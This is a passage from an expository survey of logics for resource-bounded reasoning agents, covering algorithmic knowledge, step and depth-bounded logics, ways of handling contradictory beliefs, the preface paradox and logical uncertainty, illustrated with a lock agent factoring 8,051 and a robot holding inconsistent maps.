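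Chen and colleagues prefer belief levels to running an ordinary reasoning program and stopping it after a fixed time. A level gives the designer an understandable description of what the agent will conclude, whereas a timeout may stop the program at an arbitrary point.

However, belief levels measure the number of assumptions, not the amount of calculation. An agent that has stored p₁ and a chain of a thousand conditionals ("if p₁ then p₂", "if p₂ then p₃", ...) believes the last statement at level 0, because unit propagation does not count as effort. A programmer could also write out the arithmetic of a division as clauses and store the two numbers as facts, and unit propagation alone would compute the remainder. If the programmer did this for all 23 primes up to 83, the lock agent would believe at level 0 that 8,051 is not prime. Belief levels are therefore the wrong measure for distinguishing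 ten divisions from 23.

### Asking the agent's own procedure

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a more direct measure in 1994, called algorithmic knowledge. The modeller gives the agent a procedure for answering questions, and the clause is:

The agent knows φ if and only if its procedure returns "yes" when asked about φ.

The procedure may also return "no" or "don't know". Rohit Parikh had described a similar arrangement in 1987, with an explicit limit on effort. According to Klassen and colleagues, Parikh's agent has a database and a procedure that takes a question and a resource bound. The procedure runs until it reaches the bound, then either answers the question or returns "I don't know".

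In the lock example, suppose the agent's procedure tries the primes in increasing order and may make ten divisions. It divides 8,051 by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29, and each division leaves a remainder. It can't conclude that 8,051 is prime, because it hasn't tried the primes from 31 to 89, so it returns "don't know". On this account, the agent knows the axioms and the conditional about the lock but does not know that the lock stays shut.

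The same procedure classifies 8,052 with one division and 113 with four. It gives the right answer for every whole number from 2 to 960, since any composite number in that range has a prime factor no larger than 29. The first number it cannot classify is 961, which is 31². Among very large numbers, it identifies about 84% as composite and returns "don't know" for the rest. A designer can work all this out in advance, which the possible-worlds model did not allow.

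In Parikh's version, a question may change the database. If the agent stores the fact that no prime up to 29 divides 8,051, it can continue from 31 the next time somebody asks. Its second set of ten divisions takes it to 71. The third time, it tries 73, 79 and 83, and finds the factorisation. Its earlier work lets it give a different answer to the same question, although nobody has told it anything new about the number. Klassen and colleagues suggest that such a model could describe Socratic questioning, where a series of well-chosen questions leads somebody to realise what they implicitly knew.

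The verdict depends entirely on the procedure. For example, an agent that rewrites 8,051 as a difference of two squares can factor it without trial division. The clause also doesn't require the procedure to give correct answers. A procedure that returned "prime" whenever ten divisions found no factor would be wrong about 8,051, so a modeller who wants to describe knowledge has to require that the procedure's "yes" answers be true.

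Artemov and Kuznets (2014) make a more general criticism in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, which is that the logic of algorithmic knowledge contains no measure of effort and so cannot express how much harder one question is than another. They compare tic-tac-toe with chess. The rules of both games determine which strategies avoid losing, but an adult can learn such a strategy for tic-tac-toe, while nobody has found one for chess. A modeller could represent this difference by limiting the agent to fast procedures, but the limit would be part of the model and could not be stated in the logic. The approach also requires the modeller to know the agent's procedure. Programmers know it for trial division, but researchers have to test a language model to find its limits.

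### Counting steps

Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed step logic, which represents how an agent's beliefs change over time as it reasons. The agent's beliefs at each step result from applying its rules to its beliefs at the previous step. If the lock agent does one division per step, it does not believe at step 10 that 8,051 is composite, but it does at step 23.

Tracking steps lets an agent reason about what it has not concluded. Robert Moore gave the example of somebody who thinks, "If I had an older brother, I would know about it; I don't know of one; so I don't have one." If "know" means implicit belief, the second premise may be very hard to check, since the agent has to make sure that no chain of reasoning from its beliefs leads to the conclusion that it has an older brother. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis took the premise to mean that the agent has not already drawn that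 conclusion, which is easy to check. Klassen and colleagues find this too inflexible and suggest reading the first premise in terms of effort, as "If I had an older brother, it would be obvious to me."

In active logic, a successor to step logic, an agent's beliefs also grow over time. But Mark Jago pointed out that in one version from 1995, the agent believes every tautology from time 0. That version represents a belief by the set of possible worlds where it is true. All tautologies are true in the same worlds, so an agent that believes one tautology also believes all the others.

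Ho Ngoc Duc's 2001 doctoral thesis contains two further attempts. The first adds an operator that means "after some effort". An agent that knows A and "if A then B" may come to know B after some effort, but it may never make the effort or may spend its time on other inferences. This describes an agent that is competent without being omniscient. However, "some effort" could be one step or 10^297, so the logic doesn't distinguish solving tic-tac-toe from solving chess.

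Duc's second attempt therefore numbers the operators, so that the agent can know A in 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps, and so on. Artemov and Kuznets credit him with the idea but describe the project as unfinished. Klassen and colleagues point out that the logic's user must do most of the work, by supplying functions that give the number of steps each kind of statement takes.

Artemov and Kuznets also raise a problem about what the number means. If "the agent knows A in n steps" means that n steps are enough when it chooses the right ones, then an agent with bad luck or a bad strategy could take n steps and learn nothing. In the lock example, dividing by 83 shows in a single step that 8,051 is composite, so on this reading the agent can reach the conclusion within ten divisions. It fails only if we require it to use its own method, which starts from 2.

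Belief levels have the same feature, because a statement is in level k + 1 if *some* split leads to it, whether or not the agent would choose that split. The levels therefore describe an agent that always chooses the best split. A designer who wants to know what a robot will believe in ten seconds should be careful with any logic like this, because the robot's own method may find less than the best method could.

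### Reasoning as a series of mental operations

Other logicians name each step instead of numbering it. In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, Rasmussen (2015) responds to the dilemma about easy steps by separating knowledge from reasoning. His logic tracks how the agent's state changes during reasoning.

*A Logical Theory of Belief Dynamics for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2016) describes an agent with explicit beliefs in a working memory and background knowledge in a long-term memory. The agent changes its explicit beliefs through four operations: perceiving something, forgetting something, joining two beliefs with "and", and inferring one statement from another when its background knowledge contains the link between them.

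In their example, two robots, Anne and Bob, look after a person who signals with a coloured light. Red means that she needs help and green means that she is resting. Anne knows both signals, but Bob knows only the red one. When the light turns red, both robots perceive it and believe that it is red, but they don't believe that the person needs help until they infer it from the signal. Even then, Anne needs another inference to believe that Bob believes it too. If the light turns green and both try to infer that the person is resting, only Anne succeeds.

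The theory describes well how missing background knowledge limits an agent, but it makes some hard inferences too easy. Balbiani and colleagues assume that background knowledge is closed under logical consequence. If the lock agent keeps the axioms of arithmetic in long-term memory, that memory already includes the fact that 8,051 is 83 × 97, and the agent needs only one inference to get from the statement about the lock to the conclusion that it stays shut. Explicit beliefs have a similar problem. An agent that explicitly believes a statement also explicitly believes every statement that is equivalent to it given the agent's background knowledge. All theorems are equivalent to one another, so an agent that comes to explicitly believe one trivial theorem believes all of them at once.

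### Does the knowledge come with a proof?

Artemov and Kuznets use complexity theory to test whether a logic avoids this kind of result. They start from the observation that if a logic describes an agent as knowing F, the agent should have a feasible way of getting to F. Their test has two versions:

- A logic passes the weak test if, whenever it is a theorem of the logic that the agent knows F, there is a proof of F whose size is at most polynomial in the size of *the statement that the agent knows F*.
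- It passes the strong test if, in addition, a single algorithm can construct a proof of F from that statement in polynomial time.

Artemov and Kuznets compare the proof with the statement that F is known, instead of with F itself, and they use two famous theorems to explain why. Fermat's Last Theorem is short, but writing it down never helped anyone prove it. The computer proof of the four-colour theorem, by contrast, produced a long expression from which another computer can recover and check the whole proof. A statement of knowledge that includes such an expression gives its reader a way to prove the theorem.

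Standard epistemic logic almost certainly fails both tests. Its formula for "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F, so passing the weak test would require every theorem to have a proof of size polynomial in the theorem's length. The theorems include all propositional tautologies, so this would make the complexity classes NP and co-NP equal, which most experts doubt. Passing the strong test would require P = NP, which most experts also doubt. Duc's "after some effort" almost certainly fails both tests too, because it adds only a few symbols however much effort is needed.

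Artemov and Kuznets then add information to the statement of knowledge, one piece at a time, starting with the number of steps. The agent learns an axiom in one step, and if it learns A in m steps and "if A then B" in n steps, it learns B in m + n + 1. A conclusion from two axioms thus takes three steps, and combining it with a third axiom takes five. A statement that the agent knows F in n steps counts as having a size greater than n, and F has a proof of roughly n lines. This logic passes the weak test if proof size is measured in lines. If the statement also records how the steps fit together, the logic passes the weak test even when proof size is measured in symbols. If it also records the axiom used at each starting point, an algorithm can rebuild the proof without guessing, and the logic passes the strong test. The result is a form of justification logic, where every statement of knowledge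 includes a reason.

By this test, the pair 83 and 97 is a good justification for 8,051 in the lock example, since anyone can check it with one multiplication. Two 300-digit primes justify their product equally well, although no feasible amount of trial division would find them. The test therefore applies to a theory of knowledge and does not predict whether an agent with a given budget will find the justification. It also covers only what the agent knows outright. Artemov and Kuznets leave what the agent knows given certain assumptions to future work.

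### Modelling another limited agent

Agents often have to predict what other agents will conclude. Klassen and colleagues describe a teacher who truthfully announces that an exam covers only the first five chapters of a textbook and that she expects it to be easy. The announcement should help the students decide how to prepare, but standard epistemic logic can hardly explain why. It treats the students as logically omniscient, so they would already know every consequence of the textbook and find no question about those consequences hard.

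*Belief and Incompleteness* shows how an agent goes wrong when it treats another as omniscient. The first agent knows that chess is finite and that the rules therefore determine whether White can force a win. When it learns that the second agent knows the rules, it concludes that the second agent also knows whether White can force a win. The second agent draws the same conclusion about itself, although it could never carry out the calculation.

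A common approach is to assume that an agent is perfectly rational and then make allowances for its limits. Jago (2006), in *Belief and bounded rationality*, discusses two well-known versions, the principle of charity and Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. He argues that it is hard to say how these allowances should work, and proposes a model that does not start from perfect rationality.

Predictions can still be unreliable when a model includes an agent's limits from the start. In *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources*, Alechina, Logan and colleagues model a group of bounded reasoners who reason about each other, and find that these reasoners can ascribe beliefs to one another incorrectly. For example, suppose an observer knows the lock agent's beliefs, its rules and its budget of ten divisions, and assumes that it tries small primes first. The observer predicts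 that the agent will not find a factor. But if the agent works down from the square root, it tries 89 and then 83, and finds a factor after two divisions.

If agents have bounded memory and computing power, they cannot be guaranteed to ascribe beliefs to each other correctly even in the limit, however long they reason. An agent with room for ten statements has to drop one when it derives an eleventh, and an observer who does not know which one was dropped may keep ascribing to the agent a belief it no longer has. If the observer knows the other agent's reasoning strategy, including which statements it prefers to work on, the observer's ascriptions are correct in the limit. An observer who predicts another agent by simulating it therefore needs to copy the order in which it works on statements as well as its rules.

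Arthaud and Rinard (2023), in *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, study a different limit, the number of layers of "she knows that he knows" an agent can handle. "It is raining" has depth 0, "Bob knows that it is raining" has depth 1, and "Carol knows that Bob knows that it is raining" has depth 2. They give each agent a depth, and an agent knows a statement only if the agent's depth is at least the statement's.

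They apply this to the muddy children puzzle. In a group of children, k have muddy foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and then repeatedly asks whether anybody knows that she is muddy. If k is 1, the muddy child sees no mud and answers immediately. If k is 2, each muddy child sees one other muddy child, who does not answer the first time. That child must have seen mud too, so each concludes that her own forehead is muddy and answers the second time. Each additional muddy child adds a layer of reasoning about the others.

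Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child can solve the puzzle only if she has a depth of at least k − 1 and knows that she does. These conditions are sufficient if she also knows that another child has a depth of at least k − 2, that this child knows something similar about another, and so on. In their logic, announcements use up depth. After hearing an announcement of depth 2, an agent of depth 5 has a depth of 3 left, while an agent of depth 1 cannot tell whether anyone has made it.

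However, an agent in this logic still knows every consequence of what it knows, as long as the consequence is within the agent's depth. "The lock stays shut" has depth 0, so even the shallowest agent knows it without doing any division.

### Do these measures depend on notation?

A critic may object that these logics measure sentences instead of beliefs. Suppose an agent has stored "p or q" and "if p or q, then r". It does not believe r at level 0, because unit propagation has nothing to start from. It has to split on p, which puts r in level 1. But if its programmer had used a single letter, a, for "p or q", the agent would have stored a and "if a then r", and the same argument would have put r in level 0.

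Klassen and colleagues make a related complaint about an earlier logic that stores only clauses. At level 0, an agent in that logic cannot believe "p and q, or else r and s" without believing one of the two halves. They see no philosophical or psychological reason to think that knowledge consists of clauses, so in their version the agent stores sets of partial descriptions of the world. It can then believe the whole statement without believing either half. But its beliefs still depend on how a statement is written. An agent told separately that it is Monday and that it is raining or snowing believes at level 0 that "it is Monday, and it is raining or snowing", but not that "it is Monday and raining, or it is Monday and snowing".

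The problem affects Artemov and Kuznets's test too, as they acknowledge. If every proof had size 1, any logic would pass. And the number 1,000 takes only four digits to write, so a statement that the agent knows F in 1,000 steps could be much shorter than the proof. They avoid this by counting the number's value towards the size of the statement, so 1,000 adds 1,000 rather than four.

Treating equivalent statements as requiring the same effort would remove the dependence altogether, but it would also make the hardest theorem as easy as the easiest, since all theorems are equivalent. Artemov and Kuznets find this flaw in a logic of groups with limited resources, where resources sufficient to bring about one outcome are sufficient for every equivalent outcome. Resources that let a player avoid losing at tic-tac-toe would also let her avoid losing at chess. The same assumption is why agents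 instantly know tautologies in active logic and theorems in the logic of Balbiani and colleagues.

The form of a sentence should affect what an agent believes, because it affects how much work a machine has to do. An agent told that the lock opens only if 83 × 97 is prime can conclude without any division that the lock won't open, but if the number is written as 8,051, it needs 23 divisions, trying each prime in turn. The objection to letting form matter is stronger when the difference in form makes no real work for the machine. In the earlier logic that Klassen and colleagues criticise, an agent can believe "p or q" at level 0 without believing "p or not not q" at that level, although almost any program could cancel the two negations as it reads the sentence.

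Broad conclusions hold under many changes of notation. Artemov and Kuznets note that their test works with any standard axioms of propositional logic, because a computer can translate proofs from one set to another in polynomial time. Exact numbers, such as "level 1" or "ten divisions", are less robust. Ten divisions are too few for 8,051 if the agent receives the number in decimal form and tries the primes from 2 upwards. A designer has to specify both details before asking what the agent will believe when its time is up.

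## How can an agent hold contradictory beliefs without believing everything?

At a high enough belief level, an agent whose stored clauses contradict each other believes every statement, even if the contradiction is about something trivial. If one wrong fact about a street contradicts a robot's other stored clauses, the robot would also believe both that its battery is full and that it is empty. To prevent this, its designer has to block the argument that leads from one contradiction to every other statement.

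### From one contradiction to every statement

Suppose a delivery robot has stored four statements:

1. Nassau Street runs east–west.
2. The railway runs north–south.
3. The street and the railway are parallel.
4. The battery is charged.

To keep things simple, assume that the street and the railway each run in one of these two directions. The robot can now prove that the library is on fire:

- The railway runs east–west, because the street does and the two are parallel.
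- Therefore the railway runs east–west or the library is on fire, since an "or" statement is true if either part is.
- The railway does not run east–west, because it runs north–south.
- Therefore the library is on fire.

The proof uses no facts about the library, so the robot could use the same steps to prove that the library is not on fire. Logicians call this explosion. Explosion is hard to prevent because the robot needs each step for other reasoning. For example, it uses the last step when it knows that a parcel is in the van or the depot, finds that the parcel isn't in the depot, and concludes that it is in the van.

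An agent can check for contradictions before reasoning, but to be safe it has to test the whole set of statements at once. Comparing statements in pairs would miss the robot's conflict, because any two of its first three statements can be true together but all three cannot. With 100 basic statements there are 2^100 combinations of true and false, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Good programs avoid most of this work in many cases, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every set. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem is as hard as any in the class NP.

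An agent with a fast and reliable test for consistency could quickly find out whether any given statement follows from its beliefs, because a statement A follows from them exactly when adding "not A" produces a contradiction. That would make the agent far too powerful for a resource-limited reasoner. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, cite Christopher Cherniak's argument that creatures with memories like ours need a small short-term store, which they can search and check quickly but not exhaustively. Such creatures will miss some contradictions, so they need a way to reason safely with contradictory beliefs.

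### Keeping conflicting beliefs apart

The robot's beliefs about Princeton come from the philosopher David Lewis, who reported in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982) that he had once held all three. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how such a person would behave. When asked which way is north, he points at right angles to the street if he is on Nassau Street, and along the track if he is on the train. Each answer fits a consistent map on which the street and the track are parallel. Both run east–west on the first map and north–south on the second. Lewis concluded that his beliefs were in fragments, each consistent in itself, and that different fragments guided him at different times.

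A logician could instead model Lewis as having a single inconsistent set of beliefs and stop the contradiction from implying everything. Egan argues that this would explain less. It is unclear how somebody would act if he thought Princeton was geometrically impossible, and Lewis did not choose directions at random or read up on strange geometries. He followed one map in some places and the other map elsewhere, as we would expect if he had two consistent sets of beliefs.

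*Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* contains a logic for such an agent, which Fagin and Halpern picture as a "society of minds". In place of the single set W′, the agent has a non-empty set of worlds for each of its frames of mind. The clause is:

The agent believes φ if and only if, in at least one frame of mind, φ is true at every world.

If the robot has a frame for each map, it believes that the street runs east–west and also believes that it does not. But it does not believe the single statement "the street does and does not run east–west", because no world makes this true. The proof about the library fails because the robot never has both conflicting premises in the same frame.

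The drawback is that the robot can't always join two beliefs with "and". It has stored "the street runs east–west" and "the railway runs north–south", but neither frame contains both. *Complexity results for logics of local reasoning and inconsistent belief* (2005) investigates a series of logics that weaken by degrees the rule that an agent who believes two things also believes their conjunction. A robot with only two frames still follows a weaker form of the rule. If it has three beliefs, at least two must be in the same frame, and in that frame it believes that at least two of the three are true.

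Each frame is still closed under classical logic, which makes the model awkward for contradictions that nobody has found. In the earlier lock example, a locksmith contradicted what the agent's arithmetic implied, but the conflict would not appear until the 23rd division. Since every frame must contain a possible world, the modeller has to put the locksmith's claim in a separate frame from the start, and has to have done the division already to know this. The agent can also end up believing everything if it pools its frames. Fagin and Halpern define implicit belief roughly by such pooling, and the robot's two maps have no world in common, so the robot implicitly believes everything.

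This logic doesn't specify when the agent uses which frame. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) does so with an access table, which lists the situations an agent may face and the information available to it in each. In one example, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. We could describe both witnesses as believing that the culprit had a beard and that he did not, but their access tables differ. The robot's table has one row for the street and one for the train.

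The same format can represent information that an agent can access in some situations but not others. Jack can say where Beatrice Ogden lives when he hears her name, but he cannot name her when he hears her apartment number. In their later paper, Elga and Rayo put a coherent set of credences in each row, and the agent chooses the action with the best expected result according to the row for its current situation.

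A full model also needs a rule for which fragments a new fact updates. Egan points out that if every new fact reached every fragment, the fragments would become more and more alike, and it would be hard to explain how anyone came to have them. He thinks keeping fragments separate can even be rational, because an agent that cannot help forming some beliefs unreliably is better off if those beliefs guide only a little of its behaviour and do not spread through inference to its other beliefs.

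### Can fragments fit any behaviour?

A modeller who can divide beliefs into fragments however they like could give the robot a different map for every street corner and so match whatever it did. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that fragmentation theory then explains nothing. The theory predicts that someone who believes p will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active, but he sees no account of what "active" means except that the fragment is guiding behaviour. The prediction therefore amounts to saying that people act as if p is true when they are disposed to do so.

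A weaker claim is that somebody who believes p will *sometimes* act as if p is true, but this is also true of people who don't believe p. Suppose you tell Norby that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. Norby knows that the tooth isn't gold, but he may talk as if it were to keep the conversation going.

Elga and Rayo reply that the situations in an access table should be specific enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but general enough to describe it systematically. By this standard, a table is informative if two rows account for a thousand of the robot's answers, but not if each answer needs its own row. This does not fully meet the objection, since a modeller could still adjust the rows after seeing the answers. A fair test would be to fix the rows first and then try the robot somewhere new, such as a bridge where the street crosses the railway.

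Other philosophers treat fragments as real structures in the mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that a new environment opens a new fragment, so someone who learns about pastries in a Portuguese class may store what she learns apart from everything else she knows about them. Aronowitz (2023), in a review of the collection *The Fragmented Mind*, notes that this view avoids the worry about triviality because there is a fact about how many fragments a person has.

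But such a claim can turn out to be false. Norby cites evidence that recalling a memory depends on cues, even within one memory system. A picture of an octopus may bring back facts about octopuses but none about spiders, although the same system stores both. Fragments would then not match the divisions that psychologists have found. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* presents this as a dilemma, since the notion of a fragment may either have too little content to explain much or conflict with the evidence.

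The boundaries between sets of beliefs are easier to establish for some artificial agents. If a programmer gives the robot two map files, anyone with access to the code can see which file it opens on the train. Contradictory answers from a language model are harder to interpret because nobody has written separate files of beliefs for it.

Even when an agent's behaviour varies, a divided mind may not be the reason. Egan describes Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* when asked, but says "Yes, of course" when somebody asks whether the name was Gretl. He says both questions require the same information. Aronowitz disagrees, because the second question supplies the name, which leaves Lucille less to remember. A modeller should therefore check whether one of the questions contained part of the answer before assigning two fragments to an agent.

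### Letting a statement be both true and false

Nuel Belnap took a different approach in 1977. He wanted a logic for a computer that answers questions using reports from several sources, which may disagree without anyone noticing. His computer marks a basic statement T if a source has asserted it and F if a source has denied it. A statement can therefore have T alone, F alone, both marks or neither, as in Levesque's situations.

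The marks of a compound statement follow from the marks of its parts by the same rules as in Levesque's logic. The computer infers a statement if every marking that gives T to everything in the database also gives T to that statement.

This blocks the proof about the library. Suppose "the railway runs east–west" has both marks, "the street runs east–west" and "the battery is charged" have only T, and "the library is on fire" has neither. All four stored statements have T. So does "the railway runs east–west or the library is on fire", because its first part has T. "The railway does not run east–west" also has T, because "the railway runs east–west" has F. The last step of the proof is invalid because it goes from these two statements, which have T, to "the library is on fire", which does not.

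The robot can still infer that the street runs east–west, that the railway runs north–south and that its battery is charged. It infers both that the street and railway are parallel, because this is in its database, and that they are not, because their directions differ. The contradiction affects its answer about whether they are parallel, but not its answer about the battery.

Belnap's logic rejects the last step even when the data are consistent. If the robot has stored only that the street runs east–west and that the lines are parallel, it cannot infer that the railway runs east–west, because it has to allow for "the street runs east–west" having both marks. Graham Priest later proposed considering only markings with no more conflicts than the data require. This restores ordinary reasoning from consistent data, but the agent has to search for those markings, which takes a lot of computation.

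Without that search, reasoning in Belnap's logic can be fast. Levesque showed this for his own logic in 1984. If the database and the question both consist of clauses, the computer only needs to match each clause in the question with a stored clause whose parts all appear in the question's clause. This takes time at most proportional to the length of the database times the length of the question.

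### Repairing the stored set

An agent can keep its logic unchanged if it avoids using all the conflicting statements at once. It reasons from its belief base, the finite set of statements it has stored. Song models how an agent can privately add a belief to such a base, but adding statements never removes a contradiction.

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed in 1970 to reason from maximal consistent subsets. These are parts of the base that are consistent but would become inconsistent if the agent added any other stored statement. The robot's base has three, each of which leaves out one of the first three statements and includes the one about the battery. A cautious robot believes only what follows from every subset, so it believes that its battery is charged but has no opinion about the direction of either line. It can still infer that the street runs east–west or the railway runs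 north–south, because each subset implies at least one of the two. A bold robot believes whatever follows from at least one subset, so it believes that the street runs east–west and also that it runs north–south, much like the robot with two fragments.

The number of maximal consistent subsets can grow very quickly. A base with 20 unrelated pairs of contradictory statements has 2^20 of them, over a million, because each subset contains one statement from each pair. Complexity theorists have shown that deciding whether a statement follows from every such subset is probably harder than deciding ordinary logical consequence. No fast method is known, even for a program that could test consistency instantly.

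An agent can also repair the base permanently, using a theory Sven Ove Hansson developed in the 1990s. The agent finds every minimal conflict, meaning an inconsistent set of stored statements that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. It then discards at least one statement from each conflict. The robot's only minimal conflict is its first three statements. If it took the two directions from a compass and only heard from a passer-by that the lines were parallel, it can discard the third statement. Finding minimal conflicts still takes repeated consistency tests, so a robot with little time will have to repair only the part of the base it is using.

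Logic alone does not determine which statements to discard, and discarding just one may not be the best repair. When Lewis finally put his beliefs together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. He had been right that they were parallel but wrong about both directions, so no subset of his old beliefs contained the correct answer.

Hansson works with a base because it records which beliefs have support of their own. In one of his examples, you are in a town with two hamburger restaurants on a public holiday. You see someone eating a hamburger, so at least one restaurant must be open, and you see lights on in the first. Then you find a "closed" sign on its door. You should conclude that the second is open. But if you had seen only the lights before finding the sign, you would have no reason to think either was open. Before you read the sign, your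 beliefs about the restaurants have the same logical consequences in both cases, since "the first is open" already implies that at least one is. A model that stores only a logically closed set of beliefs therefore represents the two cases identically.

The different approaches give these answers about the robot's database:

| Question | Classical logic | Two fragments | Belnap's four values | Every maximal consistent subset | Revision that discards statement 3 |
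|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the street run east–west? | Yes and no | Yes on the street, no on the train | Yes | Don't know | Yes |
| Does the railway run north–south? | Yes and no | No on the street, yes on the train | Yes | Don't know | Yes |
| Are they parallel? | Yes and no | Yes | Yes and no | Don't know | No |
| Is the battery charged? | Yes and no | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the library on fire? | Yes and no | Don't know | Don't know | Don't know | Don't know |

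All four alternatives keep the contradiction from affecting the robot's beliefs about the battery and the library, but they differ in what the robot can do about the streets. With fragments, it always has a direction to follow, although at least one map is wrong. The cautious robot avoids following a wrong map but gets no directions, so it would need to take another compass reading.

### Contradictory answers from consistent data

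An agent can also contradict itself even when its database is consistent. Suppose a robot knows only that exactly two of three doors are open. *Typical Models* (Lozinskii, 2011) uses an example of this form. There are three possible cases, one for each door that might be shut. Each door is open in two of them, so the evidence that a given door is open is 2/3. If the robot answers "yes" whenever the evidence is at least 1/2, and someone asks about each door separately, it will say "yes" to all three, which contradicts what it knows.

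Lozinskii calls this oblivious reasoning, because each answer ignores the earlier ones. The robot can avoid it by adding each answer to its database before it takes the next question. Once it has answered that the first door is open, the evidence that the second is open is exactly 1/2, so it answers "yes" again. It must then conclude that the third is shut. These answers are consistent, but they take longer to compute and depend on the order of the questions, since the robot will report that the last door is shut, whichever door that is.

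Inconsistent answers contain fewer mistakes on average in this example, although Lozinskii regards them as unacceptable. The oblivious robot always gets exactly one door wrong. The consistent robot gets every door right in one case and two doors wrong in each of the others, an average of 4/3 mistakes if the three cases are equally likely. The inconsistent answers are therefore better if all mistakes are equally bad, and worse if the robot gains something only when all its answers are correct.

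Lozinskii also proves that if the agent gives k answers, the share of cases where they are all true is at least the sum of their evidence minus (k − 1). For the three doors, this bound is 2 − 2 = 0, so it allows the contradiction. The bound also implies that k answers can always be true together if each has evidence above 1 − 1/k. This threshold is 1/2 for two answers and 0.999 for a thousand.

### When inconsistent beliefs are reasonable

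In 1965, David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in her book but writes in the preface that it must contain some mistakes. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems reasonable. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

Suppose a writer's book makes 1,000 independent claims, and her credence in each is 0.999. The probability that they are all true is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, so her credence that at least one is false should be about 0.63. If the book made 7,000 such claims, that credence should be above 0.999, and she would be at least as sure that the book contained a mistake as she was of any claim in it. If she dropped one of her beliefs to restore consistency, she would give up something that her evidence strongly supports. Her credences are coherent even though her beliefs are inconsistent.

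The figure of 0.37 depends on the claims being independent. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, but the probability that they all lose is zero. Lozinskii's bound only just allows this case.

One response is that the author should not believe her claims, only consider each very probable. But almost everything that people or robots learn comes from sources that are sometimes wrong, so this would leave them with hardly any beliefs.

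The methods for handling contradictions do not help her much. Suppose her belief base contains the 1,000 claims and the statement that at least one of them is false. It has 1,001 maximal consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one statement, so a cautious agent would stop believing any of the claims in the book. Belnap's logic keeps all the claims but lets her join them with "and", so she believes both that the whole book is correct and that it is not. Fragments do not fit the case either, because she thinks about her claims and her fallibility together when she writes the preface.

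She can avoid trouble by limiting how many claims she combines in one argument. A conclusion that needs ten of them has a probability of at least 0.99, and one that needs a hundred has at least 0.90. If it needs all 1,000, she can only be sure of a probability of 0.37. To know when to stop, she has to track how strongly she believes each claim, which a list of beliefs does not record.

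## Can an agent assign probabilities to facts it could in principle prove?

After ten of its 23 divisions, the lock agent has neither found a factor of 8,051 nor shown that there is none. If it runs out of time at that point, it would help to know how likely 8,051 is to be prime. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about a statement that the agent's information already settles but that the agent has not worked out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Nobody has the computing power to find it, so it seems natural to give each of the ten digits a credence of about 1/10, even though the digit is fixed.

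### A credence for 8,051

By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N numbers near a large N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 8,051 this comes to 1/8.99, or 0.11. Yuan suggests that an agent use this figure as its credence that a number is prime before it does any divisions.

Each failed division should raise the credence. Half of all numbers are not divisible by 2, and two thirds of those are not divisible by 3 either. Continuing in this way up to 29, the share of numbers with no factor among the first ten primes is

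1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × ... × 28/29 = 0.158.

Every prime near 8,051 belongs to this group, so the share of the group that is prime is 0.111/0.158, or about 0.70. The agent's credence changes as follows:

| Primes tried | Share of all numbers that none of them divides | Credence that 8,051 is prime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.267 | 0.42 |
| 2 to 29 | 0.158 | 0.70 |
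| 2 to 79 | 0.124 | 0.89 |
| 2 to 83 | (83 divides 8,051) | 0 |

The agent is most confident just before it finds out it is wrong, but 0.70 was still a good estimate after ten divisions. Between 8,000 and 8,100, 16 numbers are not divisible by any of the first ten primes, and 11 of them, or 69%, are prime. The method is less accurate near the end. For 8,053, which is prime, it would give a probability of only 0.91 after the agent had tried all 24 primes up to 89, even though those divisions would prove that the number is prime.

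The agent in the earlier betting example had a credence of 0.9 that 8,051 is not prime. That was about right before it tried any divisors, but after five had failed, its credence should have been 0.46.

These credences treat 8,051 as if somebody had picked it at random from the numbers nearby. MacFie (2017) explains in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* why we need a whole class of questions. For a single question, the best credence would be 1 or 0, whichever was correct. We can only judge a credence as the output of a method that answers many questions.

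The choice of class affects the result. If the agent compares 8,051 with other numbers that end in 1, it starts at 0.28 instead of 0.11. If it knows that the lock's designer likes products of two large primes, it should probably start much lower. Some questions have no obvious class. Kurt Gödel suggested that the probability of a certain general statement about the digits of π rises toward 1 as we verify it for more digits. George Boolos, quoted by MacFie, responded by asking at what point the probability would exceed 0.999. For 8,051, number theory supplies a class and the frequencies. Other researchers have looked for general ways to estimate an answer from a partial argument.

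### Learning by thinking alone

Bayesians usually update credences by conditioning. When an agent learns E, its new credence in H becomes its old credence in H given E:

cr(H | E) = cr(H and E) / cr(E).

The calculation of 0.70 has this form, with H as "the number is prime" and E as "none of the first ten primes divides it". But it works only because "the number" is picked at random. If H and E are about 8,051 itself, a coherent agent that is certain of the axioms already gives E a credence of 1 and H a credence of 0, so conditioning on E changes nothing.

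Such an agent can still learn some things about mathematics. Yuan points out that an agent certain of Peano's axioms can be unsure whether they are consistent, because it cannot prove this from them, and can then condition on their consistency. But it cannot change its probabilities just by thinking longer and proving something new, as the lock agent does when it moves from 0.11 to 0.70.

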